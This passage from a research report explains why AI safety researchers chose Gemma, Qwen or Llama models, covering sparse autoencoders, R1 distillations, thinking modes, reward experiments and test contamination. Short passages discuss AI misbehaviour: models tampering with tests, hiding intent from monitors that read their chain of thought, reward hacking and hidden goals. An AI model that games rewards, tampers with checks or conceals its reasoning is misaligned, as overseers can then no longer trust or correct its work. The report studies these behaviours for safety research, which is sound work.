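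The case that Gemma's released tools drew researchers is strongest for work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing. Two major SAE benchmarks of early 2025 used Gemma 2, and so did the first studies with Anthropic's open circuit-tracing software. But alignment researchers who fine-tune models or test their behaviour have little need for SAEs, and many researchers moved to Qwen long before Alibaba offered any comparable tools.

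### How an SAE works

A single number in a model's activations is hard to interpret because it may be high for many unrelated kinds of text. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. An SAE is used to find combinations of these numbers, called directions, that each tend to accompany one concept. One feature in Gemma Scope is active on words in idioms, such as "socks" in "knock their socks off".

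Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on the release, define an SAE as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and calculates a strength for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

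$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector.

The function $\sigma$ switches most features off. Gemma Scope uses a function called JumpReLU, which compares each feature's input $z_i$ with a threshold $\theta_i$ that training also sets:

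$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0, while an input of 0.9 stays at 0.9.

Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Activating another feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ keeps the list of active features short enough to read but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for each point in the model, trained with different values of $\lambda$, so that users could choose.

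Nobody tells an SAE which concepts to look for, so researchers interpret its features afterwards from the passages that activate them.

### From SAEs to transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder reads the input to the MLP and predicts its output. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give it a different error to minimise:

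$$\lVert y_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)$ is the MLP's real output and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. A researcher can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and see which features the calculation goes through.

With a transcoder for every layer, researchers can trace how features affect one another. They run the model on a prompt and fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token takes from each earlier one. The input to a later feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. On the most direct path, a feature contributes its strength times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, apart from some scaling. These contributions form an attribution graph.

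Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer* that the method's graphs often miss features that matter for attention, because it takes the attention pattern as given. If the transcoders predict the MLPs badly, much of the influence in a graph comes from uninterpretable error terms.

### Why the tools tie researchers to a model

Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers. The smallest SAEs in Gemma Scope have 16,384 features, so each needs an encoder matrix of 16,384 by 2,304 and a decoder matrix of the same size, or about 75 million parameters in total. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to the model table in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), so the encoder matrix can't be multiplied by Llama's activations.

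An SAE can fail on another model even when the widths match. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a width of 4,096, so an SAE for Qwen3 8B would run on Llama 3.1 8B without an error message. The results would be meaningless, because the two models learned to represent concepts along different directions.

An SAE also fits only one point in one layer. Gemma Scope covers three points in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Even with the smallest SAEs, the full set has nearly 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model.

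The tools transfer between versions of the same model. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model. The model's predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. A group that fine-tunes Gemma 2 can therefore probably keep using Gemma Scope unless the fine-tuning changes the model a lot, but switching to Gemma 3 requires new tools.

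### What Google released

Google DeepMind supplied those tools on 19 December 2025, with Gemma Scope 2.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Tools for instruction-tuned versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All five models |
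| Data stored in training | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |

The first release of Gemma Scope contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different numbers of active features. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the training computation for Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took about $6 \times 10^{22}$. A single H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second, a good rate in practice, would need nearly five years to do that many. The stored activations would fill more than 22,000 one-terabyte drives.

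Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports training interpretability tools with over 1 trillion parameters in total. McDougall and colleagues also added tools that span several layers, because a model may spread one feature across them. These include cross-layer transcoders, which read the input to one layer's MLP and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They take much more compute to train, and the team made them only for the 270M and 1B models.

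Training a single SAE takes much less compute than training a suite. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, not counting the time needed to produce the activations. Many university groups could manage that for one layer, but few could do it for every layer of a 9B model. Google's release was therefore most useful to people who wanted to trace circuits or compare features across layers.

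### Benchmarks and software built on Gemma

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues), published in January 2025, compared SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations or steering the model towards it. It took its concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, sampling 500 at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The method would work with concepts from any source, but Gemma Scope provided a long, ready-made list and SAEs to test, and the benchmark contained no Llama or Qwen tasks.

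In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published *SAEBench*, for which they trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia 160M, a small research model from the non-profit EleutherAI. They also evaluated Google's own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Anyone who wanted to compare a new kind of SAE directly with these then had good reason to train it on Gemma 2 2B.

Anthropic's open circuit-tracing library, released on 29 May 2025, was less tied to Gemma. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) mentions first studies of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope. The first code example in Hanna and colleagues' paper on the library loads Gemma 2 2B, with "gemma" as shorthand for Google's transcoders. The library can't trace a model that has no transcoders, and users have to train them with other software, so someone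 new to the method would naturally start with a model that already had them.

A later PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* also lists support for Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B. The only Llama model listed is still the 1B. The library probably supported Qwen by November 2025, when Hanna and colleagues reported using models of up to 14B, because the only 14B model on the list is a Qwen.

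Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and steer models, didn't start with Gemma. It launched its programming interface in March 2024, before Gemma 2 existed, and still hosts several SAE suites for GPT-2. Gemma became much more prominent on the site later. Of the 43 models that Neuronpedia listed in November 2026, 21 were versions of Gemma, 12 were Qwen models and three were Llamas, none of them Llama 4. By contrast, researchers across science used Llama far more than Gemma. The list shows which models have tools, though, not how many people study them, and Google tends to cover every size and version of Gemma, which inflates its total.

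Gemma 2 2B also had the advantage of being small. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* describes experiments on Gemma 2 2B that ran on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, while those on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B ran on a data-centre GPU. According to PyPI's page, the 2B model runs on the free GPUs of Google Colab, an online service for running code. Some researchers might have chosen it for its size alone. But Llama 3.2 offered 1B and 3B models from September 2024, so size can't explain the whole difference in these projects' use of Gemma and Llama.

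### Whether the dates fit

Neither Google release coincides with the move away from Llama. Gemma Scope appeared eight months before Llama 4, and Gemma Scope 2 came out near the end of 2025. The second suite may have affected research in 2026, but it can't explain choices researchers made in spring 2025.

The first suite could have had a delayed effect, because researchers needed time to learn the tools and build on them. AxBench, SAEBench and the circuit-tracing library all appeared between January and May 2025. A student who began an interpretability project that summer would have found tutorials, benchmarks and labelled features for Gemma 2. Fudan University's Llama Scope provided SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, but fewer of the shared resources depended on them.

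Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, but Google didn't release a suite of interpretability tools for it for nine months. Until then, anyone who wanted Google's tools had to use Gemma 2, which came out in June 2024, slightly before Llama 3.1. If researchers were leaving Llama because it was out of date, Gemma Scope would have led them to another old model. The tools were better suited to research on interpretability methods themselves, where the model's age matters less.

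### Qwen's rise without a suite from Alibaba

Qwen's rise is hard to explain if tools decide which models researchers use. Qwen had already overtaken Llama across science when Alibaba published its first suite of SAEs in May 2026, while Gemma remained far behind both despite having Google's tools for almost two years. These totals show that a model family can become the default without a suite from its developer, but they don't rule out a strong effect of tools within interpretability.

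Alibaba's suite, which its developers describe in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, five of them dense (1.7B to 27B parameters) and two MoE (30B and 35B total parameters). Each layer has its own SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active features per token. For the MoE models, the SAEs read the activations between layers, so they don't reveal what happens inside individual experts.

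The Qwen team stressed practical uses more than research into the model's workings. In one example, Qwen3 began answering an English prompt but switched to Chinese. When the team suppressed a strongly active feature for Chinese text, the model answered in English. The team also used features to classify toxic text and to create training data for safety.

Qwen-Scope is narrower than Google's suites in some ways. It covers only the residual stream and has no transcoders, which the circuit-tracing library needs. Six of the seven models it covers are base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models at 1.7B, 4B and 8B, partly to fill that gap. Its SAEs are also trained on public text. Alibaba trained Qwen-Scope on its own pretraining data, so other groups can't repeat that training.

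Researchers were making their own tools for Qwen before Alibaba did. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) trained its own SAEs for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B with a standard library's default settings. The transcoders for Qwen3 in the circuit-tracing library probably came earlier. Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for Qwen3 by Adam Karvonen and for Qwen2.5 7B by David Chanin, both of whom had worked on SAEBench. In each case, people seem to have wanted to study Qwen first and then built the tools they needed.

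*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced how Qwen3 handles memory operations such as reading and writing, then repeated the work on Gemma 3 1B and 4B with transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2. The researchers had to identify the relevant features again because none carried over from Qwen. As models grew, the operations became detectable in the same order in both families. The tools made Gemma a convenient second model for the study, which the researchers had built around Qwen.

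Whether the tools or a model's popularity comes first probably depends on how much compute the tools take to train. An SAE for one layer takes so little that researchers can train one within months of a model becoming popular. Most universities can't train a full suite for every layer of a large model, so a company that provides one can bring research to a model that people might otherwise have ignored. Gemma Scope seems to have done this for a fairly specialised group of researchers who study SAEs themselves or trace circuits.

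### Doubts about SAEs in 2025

Google's tools could only attract researchers who thought SAEs were worth using, and the benchmarks built on Gemma gave researchers reasons to doubt that they were. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested steering by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations and asking a language model to grade the answers. The grader gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came next. Wu and colleagues concluded that "SAEs are not competitive" on either steering or detection.

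One of the better methods for detecting concepts was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations on examples that contain a concept and subtracts the average on examples that don't. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept. The calculation works on any open-weight model without a suite of tools.

The comparison may have put SAEs at a disadvantage because they had no labelled examples to learn from. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features. SAEs then nearly matched the results AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. This suggests that much of the problem was in finding the right feature. SAEs probably still trail prompting, which beat fine-tuning in the original study and needed no training.

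Many researchers had judged new SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements on that measure didn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, and that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of those tasks. They also measured a flaw called feature absorption. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest because other features respond to those words instead. Someone using that feature as a detector would have no obvious way to know which words it missed.

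*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also challenged the automatic scores that many teams use to judge whether features are interpretable. These scores depend on how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature will be active. If a model that has learned nothing can score as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the trained model uses.

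Nanda's team made both Gemma Scope suites, and he and his colleague Arthur Conmy were among SAEBench's authors. In the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, dated 16 September 2025, McDougall, Conmy, Nanda and their colleagues wrote that their views on SAE research had changed over the previous year and that they were now "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

Their lists of open problems changed accordingly. The 2024 paper had a section on improving SAEs that is missing from the 2025 paper. The newer list includes the questions of whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, and how SAEs do on those tasks. It also includes a proposal to use SAEs in auditing games, in which researchers test whether they can discover a model's hidden goal.

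The team hadn't given up on SAEs. The same paper attributes the new release to a surge of recent work that used them to analyse circuits and complex behaviour. Google trained the new SAEs with a technique called Matryoshka, which had done best on five of SAEBench's eight measures. The doubts were mainly about whether improving SAEs was a worthwhile goal in itself, and whether SAEs beat simpler methods at tasks such as steering.

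Even so, those doubts gave researchers less reason to choose Gemma. Tracing a circuit still requires transcoders, and in 2025 Gemma was the obvious model to find them for. But researchers who decided that a prompt, a probe or a difference of averages was enough could use any model with open weights. In September, Nanda was recommending Qwen3 as a default, three months before his team released its tools for Gemma 3.

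## The case that Qwen and the R1 distillations drew research on reasoning

When Nanda recommended Qwen3 in September 2025, one of its attractions was that it could answer with or without a written chain of thought, which none of Meta's Llama models could do. Safety researchers had pressing questions about reasoning models that year, and the Qwen family included many small ones. Researchers could still use Llama to study reasoning, though, because DeepSeek had built two of its six R1 distillations on Llama models.

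### Why safety researchers wanted small reasoning models

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If it is faithful, people can supervise the model by reading it. For example, a coding model might write down a plan to tamper with a test before doing it. But a model could also settle on an answer early and then write steps that merely justify it, or use a hint in the question without mentioning it. The chain of thought would still look like an explanation of the answer.

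Researchers wanted to know how faithful chains of thought are, and whether reading them would reveal bad intentions even when the prompt warns the model that someone is watching. To find out, they needed to stop a model partway through its reasoning, change a sentence, let the model continue, and repeat this many times. R1 was too big for most groups to do this. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 671B parameters, 37B of them active. Even at 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory on a server with eight H100s.

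In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, Nanda published a list of research directions for people who wanted him to supervise their work, and reasoning models were first on it. He wrote that "we understand so little about them" and that small ones such as the 1.5B Qwen distillation seemed "quite tractable to study". He expected the larger distillations to be better for research but doubted that anyone needed the full R1.

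Many of his suggestions were simple. Researchers could keep the first few lines of a chain of thought, generate the rest again and see whether the answer changed. They could edit a step that seemed important. They could also tell a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and check whether it still misbehaved but stopped writing anything suspicious. He thought the subject was so neglected that careful experiments would be worthwhile even if they never looked inside the model. For work on model internals, he proposed testing whether probes, steering vectors and SAEs worked on chains of thought, and comparing a distillation with its parent to see what the fine-tuning had changed.

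### How DeepSeek made the distillations

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. For mathematics, the reward depended mostly on whether the final answer was right. To make the distillations, Guo and colleagues instead fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples they had collected, going through the whole set two or three times.

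About 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The team had an intermediate version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct responses. It also threw out chains of thought that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

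The table shows the six distillations and their parents. The memory figures are based on the sizes in the models' names. The scores are the average percentage of problems a model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Distillation | Parent model | Weights at 16 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
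|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3 GB | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14 GB | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 28 GB | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GB | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 140 GB | 70.0 | 94.5 |

Even the smallest R1 distillation did much better on AIME 2024 than GPT-4o, a leading closed model that didn't reason at length and scored 9.3. Five of the six distillations fit on one H100. DeepSeek expected researchers to use the distillations to study how long chains of thought work.

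The distillations are an imperfect substitute for R1, however. DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's writing but did not use reinforcement learning to reward them for reaching correct answers with it. Their written reasoning could therefore be either less or more faithful than R1's. DeepSeek had also tidied the text they learned from, so their reasoning is readable partly because of that editing.

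Training a small model directly with reinforcement learning would have avoided this problem, but it took a lot of compute and worked less well than distillation. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B that way for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the R1 distillation built on the same model scored 72.6.

### Switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and built it to answer either with or without a chain of thought. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers took a model that already reasoned and fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought. Users can switch by adding "/think" or "/no_think" to a prompt. The examples without reasoning keep an empty block where the chain of thought would go.

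*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a researcher turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty block of reasoning at the start of the answer, and the model has learned to respond directly after it. Only the two flagship models, at 32B and 235B, went through the full training procedure. The smaller dense models, from 0.6B to 14B, learned both modes from the flagships.

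Qwen3 is useful for controlled comparisons because the same weights can answer with or without written reasoning. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether writing out its reasoning makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The 8B Llama distillation reasons in writing and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B doesn't, but DeepSeek's fine-tuning also changed the weights, which could affect refusals by itself. With Qwen3, the researcher can avoid this problem and compare the results of the same probe or SAE in both conditions.

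*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off on 2,417 examples, scoring whether the model identified the right links between pieces of information. With thinking on, the share of examples in which every link was correct rose from 96.1% to 97.6%, and the rate of shortcuts fell from 2.8% to 1.8%. The gains are small because the model was already close to a perfect score, but a difference in weights can't explain them, since both modes use the same weights.

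Turning reasoning on and off in one model is still not a perfect control, because Alibaba trained the two modes on different examples, and they may differ in ways unrelated to reasoning, such as tone or caution. The estimate of how much reasoning helps also depends on the exact prompt used to get an answer without it. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of models that handle images and video, had models write a chain of thought and cut it off at various points, from 0 to 2,048 tokens, to see which answer they favoured at each. For the Qwen3.5 models, cutting it at 0 tokens produces the same prompt as turning thinking off. For Qwen3.8 27B and several Gemma models, the two prompts differ by a line or a flag, and accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the chain cut at 0 tokens than with thinking off.

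The smallest models can also be awkward to run. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4B thinking variants of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes never stopped reasoning and had to be cut off at a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens. Mellum2's developers suspected that Alibaba had given its smallest models too little reinforcement learning on their own answers.

Other families have since added thinking modes. By November 2026, 13 of the 21 open models in *S1Arena-MM* had an official one, including two sizes of Gemma 4. The switch therefore does more to explain why researchers chose Qwen in 2025 than why they might choose it now.

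### Resampling one sentence at a time

One of the ideas on Nanda's list was to regenerate a chain of thought from the middle, and he supervised a study that did this systematically. In that study, *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the 14B Qwen distillation to find out which sentences in its reasoning affect the answer. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they took one chain of thought that led to a correct answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

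For each sentence $S_i$, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after it, and another 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They then compared the final answers. Often the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, which reveals little about whether the old one mattered, so they counted only the continuations in which it was clearly different. The importance of a sentence is

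$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A) \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when a different sentence replaces it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the model answered "19" in 80% of runs and "20" in the rest when the sentence stayed, and those shares were reversed when it was replaced, the importance would be about 0.83.

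One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

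Across the 20 chains, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model went back to correct itself, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but the model's earlier plans often made them inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of the model's last layer to recognise which of eight functions a sentence served, such as planning or checking. The probe did fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.71 out of 1. The researchers then looked for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention component, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These "receiver heads" attended mostly to sentences that expressed planning, doubt or checking.

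To test whether the model needs these heads, the team switched some of them off and ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems. With all 1,920 heads on, it solved the problem in 64.1% of runs. That fell to 27.7% when the team switched off the 512 heads that concentrated most strongly, and to 37.3% when it switched off 512 others spread across the same layers. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the team had to disable over a quarter of the model's heads to see it. With only 256 heads off, the model solved 48.8% without the most concentrated heads and 52.7% without the others, which is too close to tell apart.

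A small model suited this research because resampling every sentence of the 20 chains would take up to about 288,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. The 14B model's weights fit on one H100.

The results suggest that at least some of the written reasoning helps to determine the answer, but they provide little evidence about bad intentions. All ten problems were mathematical, and the team chose ones on which the model was unsure, so the model may depend much less on its written steps when a problem is easy. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and Rajamanoharan, 2025), the group later resampled sentences repeatedly to measure their resilience.

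### How Qwen and Llama respond to reinforcement learning

Researchers who wanted to watch reasoning develop had to train a model themselves, and Qwen was much easier to use for this. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared the base models of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, players can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

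Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues attributed the gap to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. This training can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so a model that almost never checks its work has little chance of learning to do so. Llama 3.1 70B showed the habits more often than the 3B model but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

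The team then tried to give Llama the same habits. They fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, and after reinforcement learning it matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, and Llama's score stayed at around 30% to 35%. In another experiment, the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to contain the habits. That also brought Llama level with Qwen, while similar text without the habits did not.

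Llama's disadvantage was therefore fairly easy to fix, at least for a 3B model on one puzzle. But Qwen didn't need the fix, so a student with a few weeks and one or two GPUs had an obvious reason to start with it.

The same difference affects research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Qwen is the more practical choice for studying reward hacking because researchers need a model that does it. But if the result depends this much on the model family, a finding from Qwen alone may not apply to other models.

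### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Another result made researchers doubt what they could conclude from training Qwen. In 2025, Shao and others found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard mathematics tests even when trained with rewards that had nothing to do with good reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that random rewards, rewards for the format of an answer, and rewards for wrong answers all worked. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised the 7B model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2, a family of fully open research models, improved little or got worse.

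A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could easily have credited the method with gains that almost any training would have produced.

One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In a study that *Checking the Checkers* describes, researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math 7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model is very unlikely to do that with problems it has never seen. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

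Other researchers think contamination is only part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually limit, or "clip", how much one update can change a model, and this could favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, so random rewards may have reinforced a useful habit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model that already favours the right answer could score higher by giving that answer more often.

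The effect isn't unique to Qwen either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development, using synthetic school-style arithmetic problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones did improve with correct rewards, and some runs on versions from mid-training, a late stage of development, also reached high accuracy with random rewards. This is consistent with the idea that these rewards bring out an ability the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

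Whichever explanation is right, Qwen is easy to train because it already has much of what the training is supposed to teach, which also makes it risky to generalise from. If researchers train Qwen to reason and its chains of thought are unfaithful, the cause could be the training, or the model could have remembered the answer and not needed the steps. Repeating the experiment on a second model family, with a test newer than both models, would help to separate these possibilities.

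The problem extends to the distillations. The 7B one is built on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the model that could complete more than half of MATH-500, and the 1.5B one is built on a model from the same series. Bogdan and colleagues took their problems from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. Their 14B model is built on a general Qwen2.5 model, and they chose problems it often got wrong, so it can't have relied on memory alone. Even so, their conclusions would be weaker if they had tested only Qwen.

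### Llama models that could reason

Bogdan and colleagues had also tested the 8B Llama distillation on the same problems. As in Qwen, sentences that planned or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than facts and calculations did. In the Qwen distillation, the sentences that received the most attention got 1.8 times as much as in an ordinary Qwen 14B reading the same text, which suggested that learning to reason had narrowed the model's focus. But they found no such difference for Llama and called their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

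The Llama distillation was good enough to serve as the main model in a study like this. It scored slightly lower than the 7B Qwen distillation on mathematics, about the same on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (49.0 to 49.1), and slightly higher on a coding test (39.6 to 37.6).

For work with SAEs, Llama was arguably the better choice in early 2025. Nanda's list suggested trying Fudan's Llama Scope SAEs on the 8B distillation, which DeepSeek had built from the same base model Fudan used to train the SAEs. He thought they would probably work better after some further training on the distillation's activations. Alibaba had released no SAEs for Qwen at that point. DeepSeek hadn't made a distillation from Gemma, so researchers couldn't use Gemma Scope to study DeepSeek's reasoning models.

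Llama was much less useful for other projects. The R1 distillations of Llama came only in 8B and 70B sizes, so a group that found the 8B model too weak had to find 140 GB of memory for the 70B model or switch to Qwen. The Llama distillations also lacked Qwen3's trained switch between thinking and non-thinking modes.

Meta intended to release a reasoning Llama. On the day Llama 4 came out, Willison found only a "coming soon" page for the reasoning model. Meta apparently never released it before moving on to the Muse series.

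It is hard to tell which distillations researchers used most, because papers vary and few explain the choice. *Thought Anchors* used a Qwen model for its main experiments and a Llama model as a check, and *ThinkSafe* also included both families. Papers like these are consistent with a gradual move towards Qwen in which Llama kept a secondary role, but there are too few to establish it.

The timing supports this explanation better than it supports the ones based on Llama 4's size or Google's tools. DeepSeek released the distillations in January 2025, so they could have contributed to a decline in Llama's share that began before Llama 4 came out in April. They probably did so mostly by attracting new projects. A group already studying refusals in Llama 3.1 8B didn't need a reasoning model, but someone who began studying chains of thought that spring had no earlier Llama results as a reason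 to stay with Llama.

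## The case for staying with Llama: comparability with earlier results

By early 2025, researchers had two years of Llama results on steering, refusal, unlearning (training a model to lose dangerous knowledge) and safety classifiers. Anyone proposing a new method for steering a model or making it refuse had to show that it beat existing methods, and many of the published figures for those methods came from Llama. The strength of this reason for staying depends on how much work a fair comparison on a new model takes and whether findings from one model family hold in another.

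### What a change of model costs

A measured effect depends on both the method and the model. Suppose a team has a new jailbreak defence, method C, and earlier papers tested methods A and B on Llama. The table gives invented figures for the share of harmful requests that each model complies with.

| Defence | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (published) | 40% (new run) |
| Method A | 30% (published) | 12% (new run) |
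| Method B | 36% (published) | 20% (new run) |
| Method C | 24% (new run) | 16% (new run) |

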